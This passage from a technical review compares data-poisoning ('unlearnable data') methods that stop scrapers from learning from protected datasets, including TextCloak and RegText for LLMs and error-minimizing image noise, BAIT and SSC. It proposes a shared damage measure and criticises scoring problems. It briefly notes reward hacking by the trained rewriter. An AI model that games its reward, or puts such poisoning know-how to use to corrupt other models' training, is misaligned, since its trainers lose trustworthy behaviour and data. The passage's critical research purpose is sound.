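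Three quarters of TextCloak's total drop comes from ARC-Challenge and MedQA, the only datasets on which it clearly pushed the model below the zero-shot baseline. On MATH, the scraper still gained 13.8 of the 17.8 points that clean data provides. TextCloak's lead over RegText there is smaller than the variation between runs. The HumanEval test has only 32 problems, so a drop of 7.3 points is about two problems.

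Qwen3-8B was also the surrogate, which gives TextCloak an advantage, so the team tested four other models on each dataset. Averaged over these 24 results, TextCloak lowered scores by 16.4 points, nearly as much as on the surrogate, but the random words lowered them by 7.3. The results were uneven, with GPT-OSS-20B falling from 86.2% to 57.2% on ARC-Challenge and Mistral-7B only from 77.6% to 76.3% on RACE.

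### Which part of the reward does the work

Zhao and colleagues retrained the rewriter with parts of the reward missing. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores and the similarity in meaning between the original and rewritten texts, averaged over the three datasets.

| Reward | ARC-Challenge | MATH | MedQA | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 42.7 | 34.5 | 41.2 | 0.96 |
| Without held-out error | 74.4 | 35.3 | 47.0 | 0.96 |
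| Held-out error only | 89.6 | 37.6 | 63.6 | 0.12 |
| Untrained rewriter | 81.8 | 36.3 | 64.7 | 0.91 |

They conclude that held-out error is the key signal. That holds for ARC-Challenge, but on MedQA a rewriter rewarded only for keeping the meaning and sounding natural still lowered the score from 67.3% to 47.0%, most of the full effect. When held-out error was the only reward, the rewriter turned the questions into something almost unrelated, and Qwen3-8B learned nearly as well as from clean data.

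That last result is odd, since removing the two limits should have allowed a stronger poison. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the limits prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. Gibberish may well raise the loss after a single training step but do little harm over a full training run. If so, the one-step test is a poor proxy for a scraper's full training run, and the limits on meaning and style happen to keep the rewriter from producing the text that the test misjudges most.

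The full method scores 42.7% on ARC-Challenge here but 37.7% in the main comparison. The appendix gives a standard deviation of 6.9 points over three runs, so the gap is within normal variation. It doesn't explain why the MATH and MedQA scores are identical in both places.

### Signs of trouble in the scoring

Some of the zero-shot scores are too low to measure knowledge. ARC-Challenge, RACE and MedQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Phi-4, a capable Microsoft model, scored 18.6%, 11.2% and 17.5% on them before fine-tuning, and GPT-OSS-20B scored 21.6% on ARC-Challenge and 22.3% on RACE. The most likely explanation is that the models often answered in a form that the scoring program didn't recognize. This is an inference from the scores, because neither the main text nor the appendices report how many answers were unreadable.

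If that's right, some of TextCloak's damage to these models may be that they stop answering in the expected format. After training on TextCloak's rewritten questions, Phi-4 scored 19.0% on ARC-Challenge, again below chance and almost the same as before fine-tuning. A scraper could fix a format problem by reading the answers more leniently, which would weaken the protection.

Other results suggest that the fine-tuning itself was unstable. Phi-4 scored 66.9% on RACE after clean training but 83.1% after training on data poisoned by word substitution. Adding five random words to the end of each question lowered Qwen3-14B's score on MMLU-Pro from 55.6% to 12.3%, below the 16.5% with TextCloak, but lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.2 points. With up to ten options per question, 12.3% is close to guessing. Random words have no link to the answers and can't serve as a shortcut, so either the training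 run or the answer format must have failed. The paper reports standard deviations only for Qwen3-8B, so it's impossible to tell how often this happens with the other models.

These doubts apply less to Qwen3-8B, whose zero-shot scores look sensible. Its fall on ARC-Challenge is also eight times the standard deviation between runs.

### A fifth of the data

TextCloak's most surprising result is that it lowered accuracy sharply even when only 20% of the training items were rewritten. Zhao and colleagues trained on 1,000 items, of which 200 were rewritten ARC-Challenge questions and the rest were clean questions from a similar science dataset. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. In the same test with medical questions, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 32.0%. When the clean questions came from the protected dataset itself, accuracy was 49.2% on ARC-Challenge and 31.3% on the medical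 questions.

With image poisons, a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 was enough to train a good classifier, so a shortcut in 200 items shouldn't stop a model from learning from the other 800. The 200 rewritten questions must actively harm the model to lower accuracy this far. UPTON had a strong effect at 25% coverage, but it taught models to confuse authors with one another, whereas TextCloak leaves every answer correct.

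Answer format doesn't easily explain this result either, because 800 clean questions should teach a model how to answer clean questions. Zhao and colleagues say that the protective patterns override the clean text, but this only restates the finding. This is the result that most needs independent replication, because it would make protection practical for owners who control only a small part of a scraper's data.

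### Countermeasures and readability

The scraper in these tests could also change the text or the training method. Zhao and colleagues report that most of the protection survived lowercasing, paraphrasing, and stripping punctuation or extra spaces. Adversarial training restored the most accuracy. The protection held under several forms of LoRA and was weakest when the scraper updated all the model's weights, which a well-funded company could afford to do.

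Three people and three LLMs rated 20 items from each dataset on a scale from 1 to 3. TextCloak's questions scored 2.82 for showing no sign of tampering, compared with 2.92 for the originals, 2.25 for word substitution and 1.35 for MEM. They scored 2.91 for usefulness, compared with 2.99 for the originals, 1.65 for word substitution and 1.94 for MEM. The rewritten text is more predictable than the original, with an average perplexity of 11.4 instead of 17.8, so a filter that looks for strange wording would not flag it. The similarity score of 0.95 is inflated because it covers the whole item, including the answer and options, which the rewriter had to leave unchanged.

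Training TextCloak's rewriter on a dataset takes between 1.5 and 20 hours on a powerful graphics processor, and applying it usually takes about a second or less per item. The data must also be in the form of questions and answers. Most web pages aren't, and a model trained on them learns to predict the page's own words, so there is no separate answer for TextCloak to leave untouched.

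## How budgets and damage compare with the image benchmarks

In their survey of unlearnable data, Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well an alteration stays hidden and how much damage it does. Comparing that trade-off across domains requires common units for both concealment and damage, which the usual figures lack. For example, the same limit of 8/255 recurs in work on photographs, captioned images and speech, but it allows a different amount of noise in each.

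### Noise in decibels

Engineers measure noise in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB stands for a tenfold ratio of power. For images they usually give the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the noise with the largest possible pixel value. For sound they give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares it with the recording itself:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{rms}(\delta)},\qquad \text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{rms}(x)}{\text{rms}(\delta)}.$$

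Here rms is the root mean square, a kind of average that ignores sign, and colour values run from 0 to 1. If the noise moves every colour value by the full 8/255, the PSNR is about 30 dB. Adding noise of the same amplitude to a speech recording with an rms level of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, gives an SNR of about 10 dB, so the speech has only ten times the power of the noise.

More than half of that 20 dB gap comes from using different formulas for images and sound. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, and measured against that variation, the images have a signal-to-noise ratio of 18 dB. The ratio for sound, measured the same way, is 8 dB lower. Speech also has pauses, when nothing masks the noise.

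These are worst cases, because noise rarely reaches its limit everywhere. Under the same limit, SafeSpeech's signal-to-noise ratio was 16 to 18 dB. HiddenSpeaker's limit of 0.005 would give 26 dB on the recording above. The noise that gave near-perfect protection of people's identities in brain recordings had one of the largest budgets, with a limit of between 0.3 and 1 standard deviation of the signal. That is roughly 10 dB down to 0 dB, where noise and signal are equally strong.

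Decibels are much more useful for ranking alterations to one kind of data than for comparing alterations to different kinds. Zhu and colleagues' limit of 0.08 on each coordinate is 4% of the width of the box around a point cloud, close to the 3% of a colour value's range that an image limit of 8/255 allows. The corresponding peak ratio is 28 dB, only 2 dB worse than for image noise, yet the clouds had obvious stray points.

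### Edges, words and rotations

Added edges and replaced words have no amplitude, but the alterations a budget allows can be counted. This count measures how much choice the data owner has, rather than how visible the changes are. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels within 8/255, so specifying one noise pattern takes about 12,600 bits. Replacing one word in a 19-word review takes at most 18 bits with a vocabulary of 10,000, and changing the edges between two pairs of atoms in an 18-atom molecule takes 14 bits. The lack of choice may help explain why error-minimizing edge changes had so little effect on molecules. But limited choice doesn't always make a poison ineffective, since a single symbol was enough to mark a review as positive.

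Human ratings are a better guide where they exist. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of TextCloak, the rewritten questions scored 2.94 out of 3 for fluency, the same as the originals, while questions with substituted words scored 2.03. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning ranked the two methods in the opposite order, giving the rewritten questions 0.95 and those with substituted words 0.97. On the same three-point scale, TextCloak lost 0.10 points for signs of tampering, and MMGuard's images, with noise at the standard 8/255, lost 0.48 for naturalness. The raters and the questions they were asked differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the 8/255 image limit is a less safe reference point than its popularity implies.

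Grammar checkers can also understate the damage. Java and colleagues report that RegText introduced grammatical errors into only 3% to 4% of sentences. But RegText inserts words such as "boll" at random positions, which would nearly always make a sentence ungrammatical, so the checker must have missed most of the errors.

For graphs and rotated objects, one can instead test whether a model trained on clean data still performs well on the altered data. Zügner and Günnemann's model, trained on the clean graph, lost only two points when a quarter of the edges changed, while networks trained on clean objects lost 23 points on objects transformed by UMT. This test can overstate the size of error-maximizing noise, which is designed to fool such a model and may still be invisible to people.

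### The share of the training gain removed

Raw drops in accuracy are no easier to compare. A ten-point drop is minor if the data would have raised accuracy by 85 points and serious if they would have raised it by ten. A more comparable measure is the share of the training gain that the alteration removes:

$$D=\frac{\text{clean}-\text{poisoned}}{\text{clean}-\text{baseline}}.$$

"Clean" and "poisoned" are the scores after training on unaltered and altered data. The baseline is the score without training on the data, which is chance for a network with random weights and the zero-shot score for a pretrained model that can already do the task. A value of 0 means no protection, and 1 means the scraper gained nothing.

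On CIFAR-10, sample-wise error-minimizing noise lowered accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%. Chance accuracy is 10%, so $D$ is 74.84/84.77, or 0.88. $D$ is 0.92 for class-wise noise and 1.04 for error-maximizing noise. For GPT-4o-mini on AG News, clean articles added 20.13 points to the zero-shot score and RegText's articles added 5.61, so $D$ is 14.52/20.13, or about 0.72. TextCloak lowered Qwen3-8B's score by an average of 17.7 points, while clean data had raised it by 11.1, so $D$ is about 1.6.

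For Qwen3-8B, a value above 1 means that the scraper lost ability the model already had, whereas for the CIFAR-10 network, which had no prior ability, it means only that the network performed below chance.

The values behind the averages also vary widely. RegText's range from 0.16 to 10.0 across 18 combinations of model and dataset. Adding up all the gains and losses before dividing gives 0.88 overall, 1.48 on IMDb, 1.11 on AG News and 0.42 on Polarity. TextCloak's value falls from 1.6 to 0.53 without ARC-Challenge and MedQA.

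CIFAR-10 is a favourable case for poisoning. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed methods for keeping data out of models, class-wise error-minimizing noise removed 0.96 of a ResNet-18's gain on CIFAR-10 but only 0.26 on a 100-class part of ImageNet, which has larger and more varied photographs. Error-maximizing noise removed 1.01 of the gain on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on the ImageNet subset. With a small vision transformer, error-maximizing noise removed only 0.63 of the gain on CIFAR-10. A method from another domain can therefore compare poorly with the CIFAR-10 results but reasonably well with those on ImageNet.

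The measure also needs a control, because it counts the harm from random changes as protection. On CIFAR-10, random noise removed only 0.05 of the gain. Random words did more damage to text. When Java and colleagues inserted them at the positions RegText would have used, Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.35 of its gain on Polarity, compared with 0.60 for RegText's own words. In TextCloak's tests, adding five random words to the end of each question removed 0.24 of Qwen3-8B's gain, while RegText removed 0.16. Much of the apparent effect of the older text methods may come from making the training data messier.

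### Where the measure fails

Dividing by a small gain from clean training makes $D$ very large. Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.7% on ARC-Challenge before fine-tuning, 74.2% after clean training and 59.7% after training on TextCloak's questions. The drop of 14.5 points relative to clean training gives a $D$ of nearly 10. Phi-4 dropped by 45.9 points on the same dataset, but its $D$ is only 0.99 because its implausibly low zero-shot score inflates the gain from clean data.

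Generated speech has no single score to put into the formula. By speaker similarity alone, $D$ for SafeSpeech on BERT-VITS2 would be about 0.73. That value would mean partial protection in a classifier, but here it means success, because the clone no longer counts as the same voice. The word error rate has no usable baseline, and combining it with similarity would require deciding how many wrong words are equivalent to a given loss of similarity.

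A high share on one task also does little to predict the share on others. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) used Taskonomy, a set of indoor photographs, to train a network on four tasks at once: recognizing the scene, finding key points, estimating depth and dividing the image into regions. Existing poisons had little effect on its performance. A cue tied to the type of room doesn't help a network estimate depth, so the network has to learn from the image content.

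Ye and colleagues propose a measure that needs no test score. For each layer's weights $\theta_l$, they look for the small change $v$ that moves the training loss most:

$$\text{SAL}(\theta_l)=\max_{\|v\|\le\epsilon}\big|\mathcal L(\theta_l+v)-\mathcal L(\theta_l)\big|.$$

A low value means that the loss is flat around the current weights, so further training changes little. Most poisons produced low values. Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing noise was an exception, even though it led to low test accuracy, and Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise corrupts learning instead of preventing it. A weakness of the measure is that the loss can also be flat because the network has already fitted the shortcut.

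Zhang and colleagues found similar evidence when they made small changes to the weights of poisoned networks by gradient descent and measured how much accuracy on clean images came back. On CIFAR-10 they recovered a lot of it, especially after error-maximizing noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had found the same difference when they retrained only the last layer. The noise with the higher $D$ on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to leave more accuracy for a determined scraper to recover.

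### The domains side by side

The table uses numbers from the studies of each domain, with $D$ calculated from their accuracies where the formula applies. "Coverage" is how much of the data the owner altered or needed to alter.

| Domain | Budget | Damage ($D$) | Coverage | Transfer to other networks | Known removal | Error-maximizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 0.88–1.04 | Nearly all, or a whole class | Good, weaker on transformers | JPEG, adversarial training | As strong |
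| Graphs, COLLAB | Up to 10% of edges; injected subgraph may exceed it | 0.14 edges, 0.45 subgraph | Nearly all for edges, less for subgraph | Uneven | Unclear | About as weak as minimizing |
| Authorship, UPTON | Synonyms, no fixed number | 0.67–0.68 | 0.46 with a quarter altered | BERT to RoBERTa | Paraphrasing untested | This is the method used |
| Spoken words, PosCUDA | 1.5% of each clip | 0.09–0.95 | All clips | Poor on one transformer | Cutting out the patch | Not tested |
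| Brain recordings | 0.3–1 standard deviation | 0.94–0.97 | All of a person's data | Good | Time shifts, in part | As strong |
| Point clouds, ModelNet40 | Chamfer distance under 0.001 (FC-EM), or rotation and scaling (UMT) | 0.71 FC-EM, 0.86 UMT | Nearly all for FC-EM | Good, but UMT fails on rotation-proof networks | Surface reconstruction; random rotation and scaling | Weaker |
| CLIP from scratch, MEM | 8/255 and three words | 0.87–0.98 | All pairs | Good | Deleting the words | 0.02–0.46 |
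| Vision-language models, MMGuard | 8/255 and a short trigger | 0.10–0.72 | All items | Figures are for unseen models | Purification, in part | As strong |
| Speech synthesis, SafeSpeech | 8/255 of the waveform | Not defined | All clips of one speaker | Good | Denoising, in part | Hides the voice less well |
| LLMs, RegText | About 1% of words or more | 0.88 | Nearly all texts | Needs no surrogate | Deleting the inserted word | Substitutions on one dataset |
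| LLMs, TextCloak | Rewritten question | 1.6 | A fifth | Uneven | Adversarial training, in part | Not tested |

Several methods match the first row, but most had a looser budget or used a cue that a scraper could delete. Incomplete coverage is the more consistent weakness. Leaving 1% of the point clouds clean cut FC-EM's share from 0.71 to 0.29. UPTON and TextCloak are the exceptions, and neither gives the model a harmless cue to use instead of the content.

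Researchers have tried error-maximizing noise in nearly every domain covered here, often as a baseline, but its failures are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues recount in their paper on linear surrogates that, on images, the noise worked only with enough gradient steps. A poor result from a single setting in another domain may therefore show only that the attack used too few steps.

### Two studies of pretrained image networks

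In the table, the networks for CIFAR-10, graphs and point clouds started from random weights, while the language models and speech synthesizers started from pretrained weights. Two studies from 2026 examined the effect of pretrained weights, but only for images.

In *When Priors Backfire* (March 2026), Li and colleagues gave the scraper a network pretrained on ImageNet and let every layer change during fine-tuning. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (May 2026) also starts from ImageNet weights but freezes the early layers. Both use noise of up to 8/255. The table gives a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10, with each study's remedy in the last column.

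| Training | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights (Li and colleagues) | not listed | 16.42% | 10.18% |
| ImageNet weights, all layers trainable (Li and colleagues) | 84.10% | 61.82% | 14.40% |
| Random weights (*Channel-Level*) | 93.40% | 18.47% | 12.34% |
| ImageNet weights, early layers frozen (*Channel-Level*) | 90.54% or 95.21% | 65.19% | 32.96% |

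A pretrained network with a new output layer can't yet predict the ten labels, so chance is still the right baseline. With that baseline, $D$ for error-minimizing noise in Li and colleagues' experiments is 0.30 on a pretrained network and about 0.92 on a network trained from scratch.

The size of the effect depends on what the network learned beforehand. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, the noise lowered the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy only from 55.73% to 55.53%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that look much less like ImageNet, it lowered accuracy from 90.96% to 37.55%, a $D$ of 0.66. Li and colleagues also kept the CIFAR-10 images and changed the pretraining data. Networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 48.58% on the noisy images, and those pretrained on SVHN reached 28.33%, so the relevance of what a network has learned seems to matter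 more than the fact that it was pretrained.

The pretrained network reached only 84.10% on clean data, about ten points less than an ordinary ResNet-18 trained from scratch, so a scraper with clean images would have done better to discard the pretrained weights. The learning rate was also low, at 0.001, and a network that changes slowly might resist a shortcut for that reason alone. However, the weights moved about as far on noisy images as on clean ones, which counts against that explanation.

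*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* cannot separate the effect of pretrained weights from the effect of freezing them. Its column for training with no frozen layers repeats the from-scratch figures, so the paper appears not to test a pretrained network with all layers trainable. It is also unclear how many blocks of layers were frozen. The text describes freezing the first block, but the 65.19% is much closer to the result for two frozen blocks (64.93%) than for one (55.48%), so the table gives two possible clean accuracies. With either one, $D$ is between 0.31 and 0.35, close to Li and colleagues' figure.

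A poison's effect depends heavily on which layers are frozen. With a poison built from autoregressive patterns, a pretrained network reached only 12.41% accuracy when its last two blocks were frozen, but 79.27% when its first two were. Li and colleagues found the same tendency. As evidence that the early layers filter out the noise, the May study reported that the features of clean and altered images kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 in the first two stages of the frozen network.

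To test this explanation, the team strengthened the supposed filter by attaching small classifiers to the early layers during pretraining, which forced those layers to pick out meaningful content. With weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, accuracy under error-minimizing noise rose from 57.71% to 72.04%, and the strongest setting reached 80.57%.

### The proposed remedies

Computing the old noise on a pretrained surrogate is not enough. When Li and colleagues did this, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 59.84%. Their method, BAIT, uses one noise pattern $\delta^j$ per class and solves

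$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),y^j\big)\quad\text{s.t.}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),y^i\big),\qquad i\ne j.$$

Here $i$ is an image's own class and $j$ is the wrong class that the noise must make it resemble. Before each noise update, a copy of the surrogate takes one training step, so that the noise accounts for what the network will learn next. The wrong class is first the one the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, then a random class, and finally the least likely one. Using only the first stage left accuracy at 23.68%, compared with 14.40% for all three. The published images have their own class's noise and their true labels.

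BAIT withstood moderate JPEG compression, but at the lowest quality tested, accuracy recovered to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way. BAIT also depends on altering nearly all of the training images. With 90% altered, accuracy was 71.88%, compared with 67.57% when training on only the clean 10%.

When only part of the data is altered, the baseline should be the score from training on the clean part alone. By that measure, at 90% coverage, BAIT removed 0.74 of the gain the altered images would have provided if left clean, and error-minimizing noise removed 0.41. At 80% coverage, error-minimizing noise removed 0.35 of that gain on the pretrained network, compared with about 0.76 on a network trained from scratch, based on Huang and colleagues' figures. Even the limited claim that an altered image contributes almost nothing is therefore weaker for pretrained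 networks.

The remedy in the May study, Shallow Semantic Camouflage (SSC), tries to get past the early layers by making the noise resemble natural image content. While the surrogate trains, it pays a penalty

$$\mathcal R=\big\|\text{Gram}(g_\theta(x+\delta))-\text{Gram}(g_{\text{ref}}(x))\big\|_F^2,$$

where $g_\theta$ gives the surrogate's early features and $g_{\text{ref}}$ those of a fixed reference network. A Gram matrix records which features tend to respond together, a rough description of texture. The noise then lowers the surrogate's classification loss as usual. SSC left the partly frozen network at 32.96%, a $D$ of about 0.7, but accuracy rose to 47.17% against the network with strengthened early layers.

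BAIT's lower accuracy doesn't show that it is the better method, because the two methods were tested on different training runs and the May study did not include BAIT. Rankings can change between the two settings. With GUE, which trains a noise generator against a classifier, Li and colleagues' fully trainable network reached 23.17% accuracy, while their partly frozen one reached 55.29%.

### Pretraining or the type of data

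By a rough calculation, pretraining explains most of the gap between images and LLMs. Error-minimizing noise removed 0.92 of the gain on CIFAR-10 when the model was trained from scratch and 0.30 when it started from ImageNet weights. Error-minimizing word substitution removed 0.17 of the gain on Qwen3-8B. Pretraining would then account for 0.62 of the 0.75 difference, or about four fifths, and the type of data for the rest.

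That fraction depends heavily on which image result is used for comparison. The pretrained result for SVHN would reduce it to about a third, and the result for CIFAR-100 would leave no difference to attribute to the type of data. The budgets also differ, because replacing one word is not equivalent to changing each pixel by up to 8/255.

Results on graphs and point clouds show that the type of data matters apart from the starting weights. The networks started from random weights, but plain error-minimizing changes removed only 0.14 of the gain on COLLAB (graphs) and 0.09 on ModelNet40 (point clouds) under the coordinate limit. On point clouds, a loss that pulled each class together raised the fraction removed to 0.71 without changing the starting weights. The plain changes failed there because the image objective doesn't produce a clear cue on point clouds.

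Pretraining does not always protect the scraper either. RoBERTa was pretrained, and UPTON still removed two thirds of its gain. The speech synthesizers were pretrained too. These models had to learn new things about particular people, such as how they write or sound, and general knowledge of language or speech may not supply that. The same explanation fits the weak effect of ImageNet weights on house numbers. It fits CLIP's results with renamed celebrities less well, because only one of the three pretrained encoders resisted the poison. An encoder's architecture or the quality of its features must matter as well.

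Separating the two causes would require training the same network on the same altered data, once from random weights and once from pretrained weights. The closest comparisons outside image classification also change the data, the poison or the network. The CLIP models trained from scratch saw captioned scenes, while the pretrained ones saw faces. Li, Liu and Gao tested optimized word substitutions on small networks and hand-made symbols on BERT. RegText would suit such an experiment because it computes its words without a surrogate model, and the same altered AG News articles could be used to train both a small classifier with random weights and a pretrained one.
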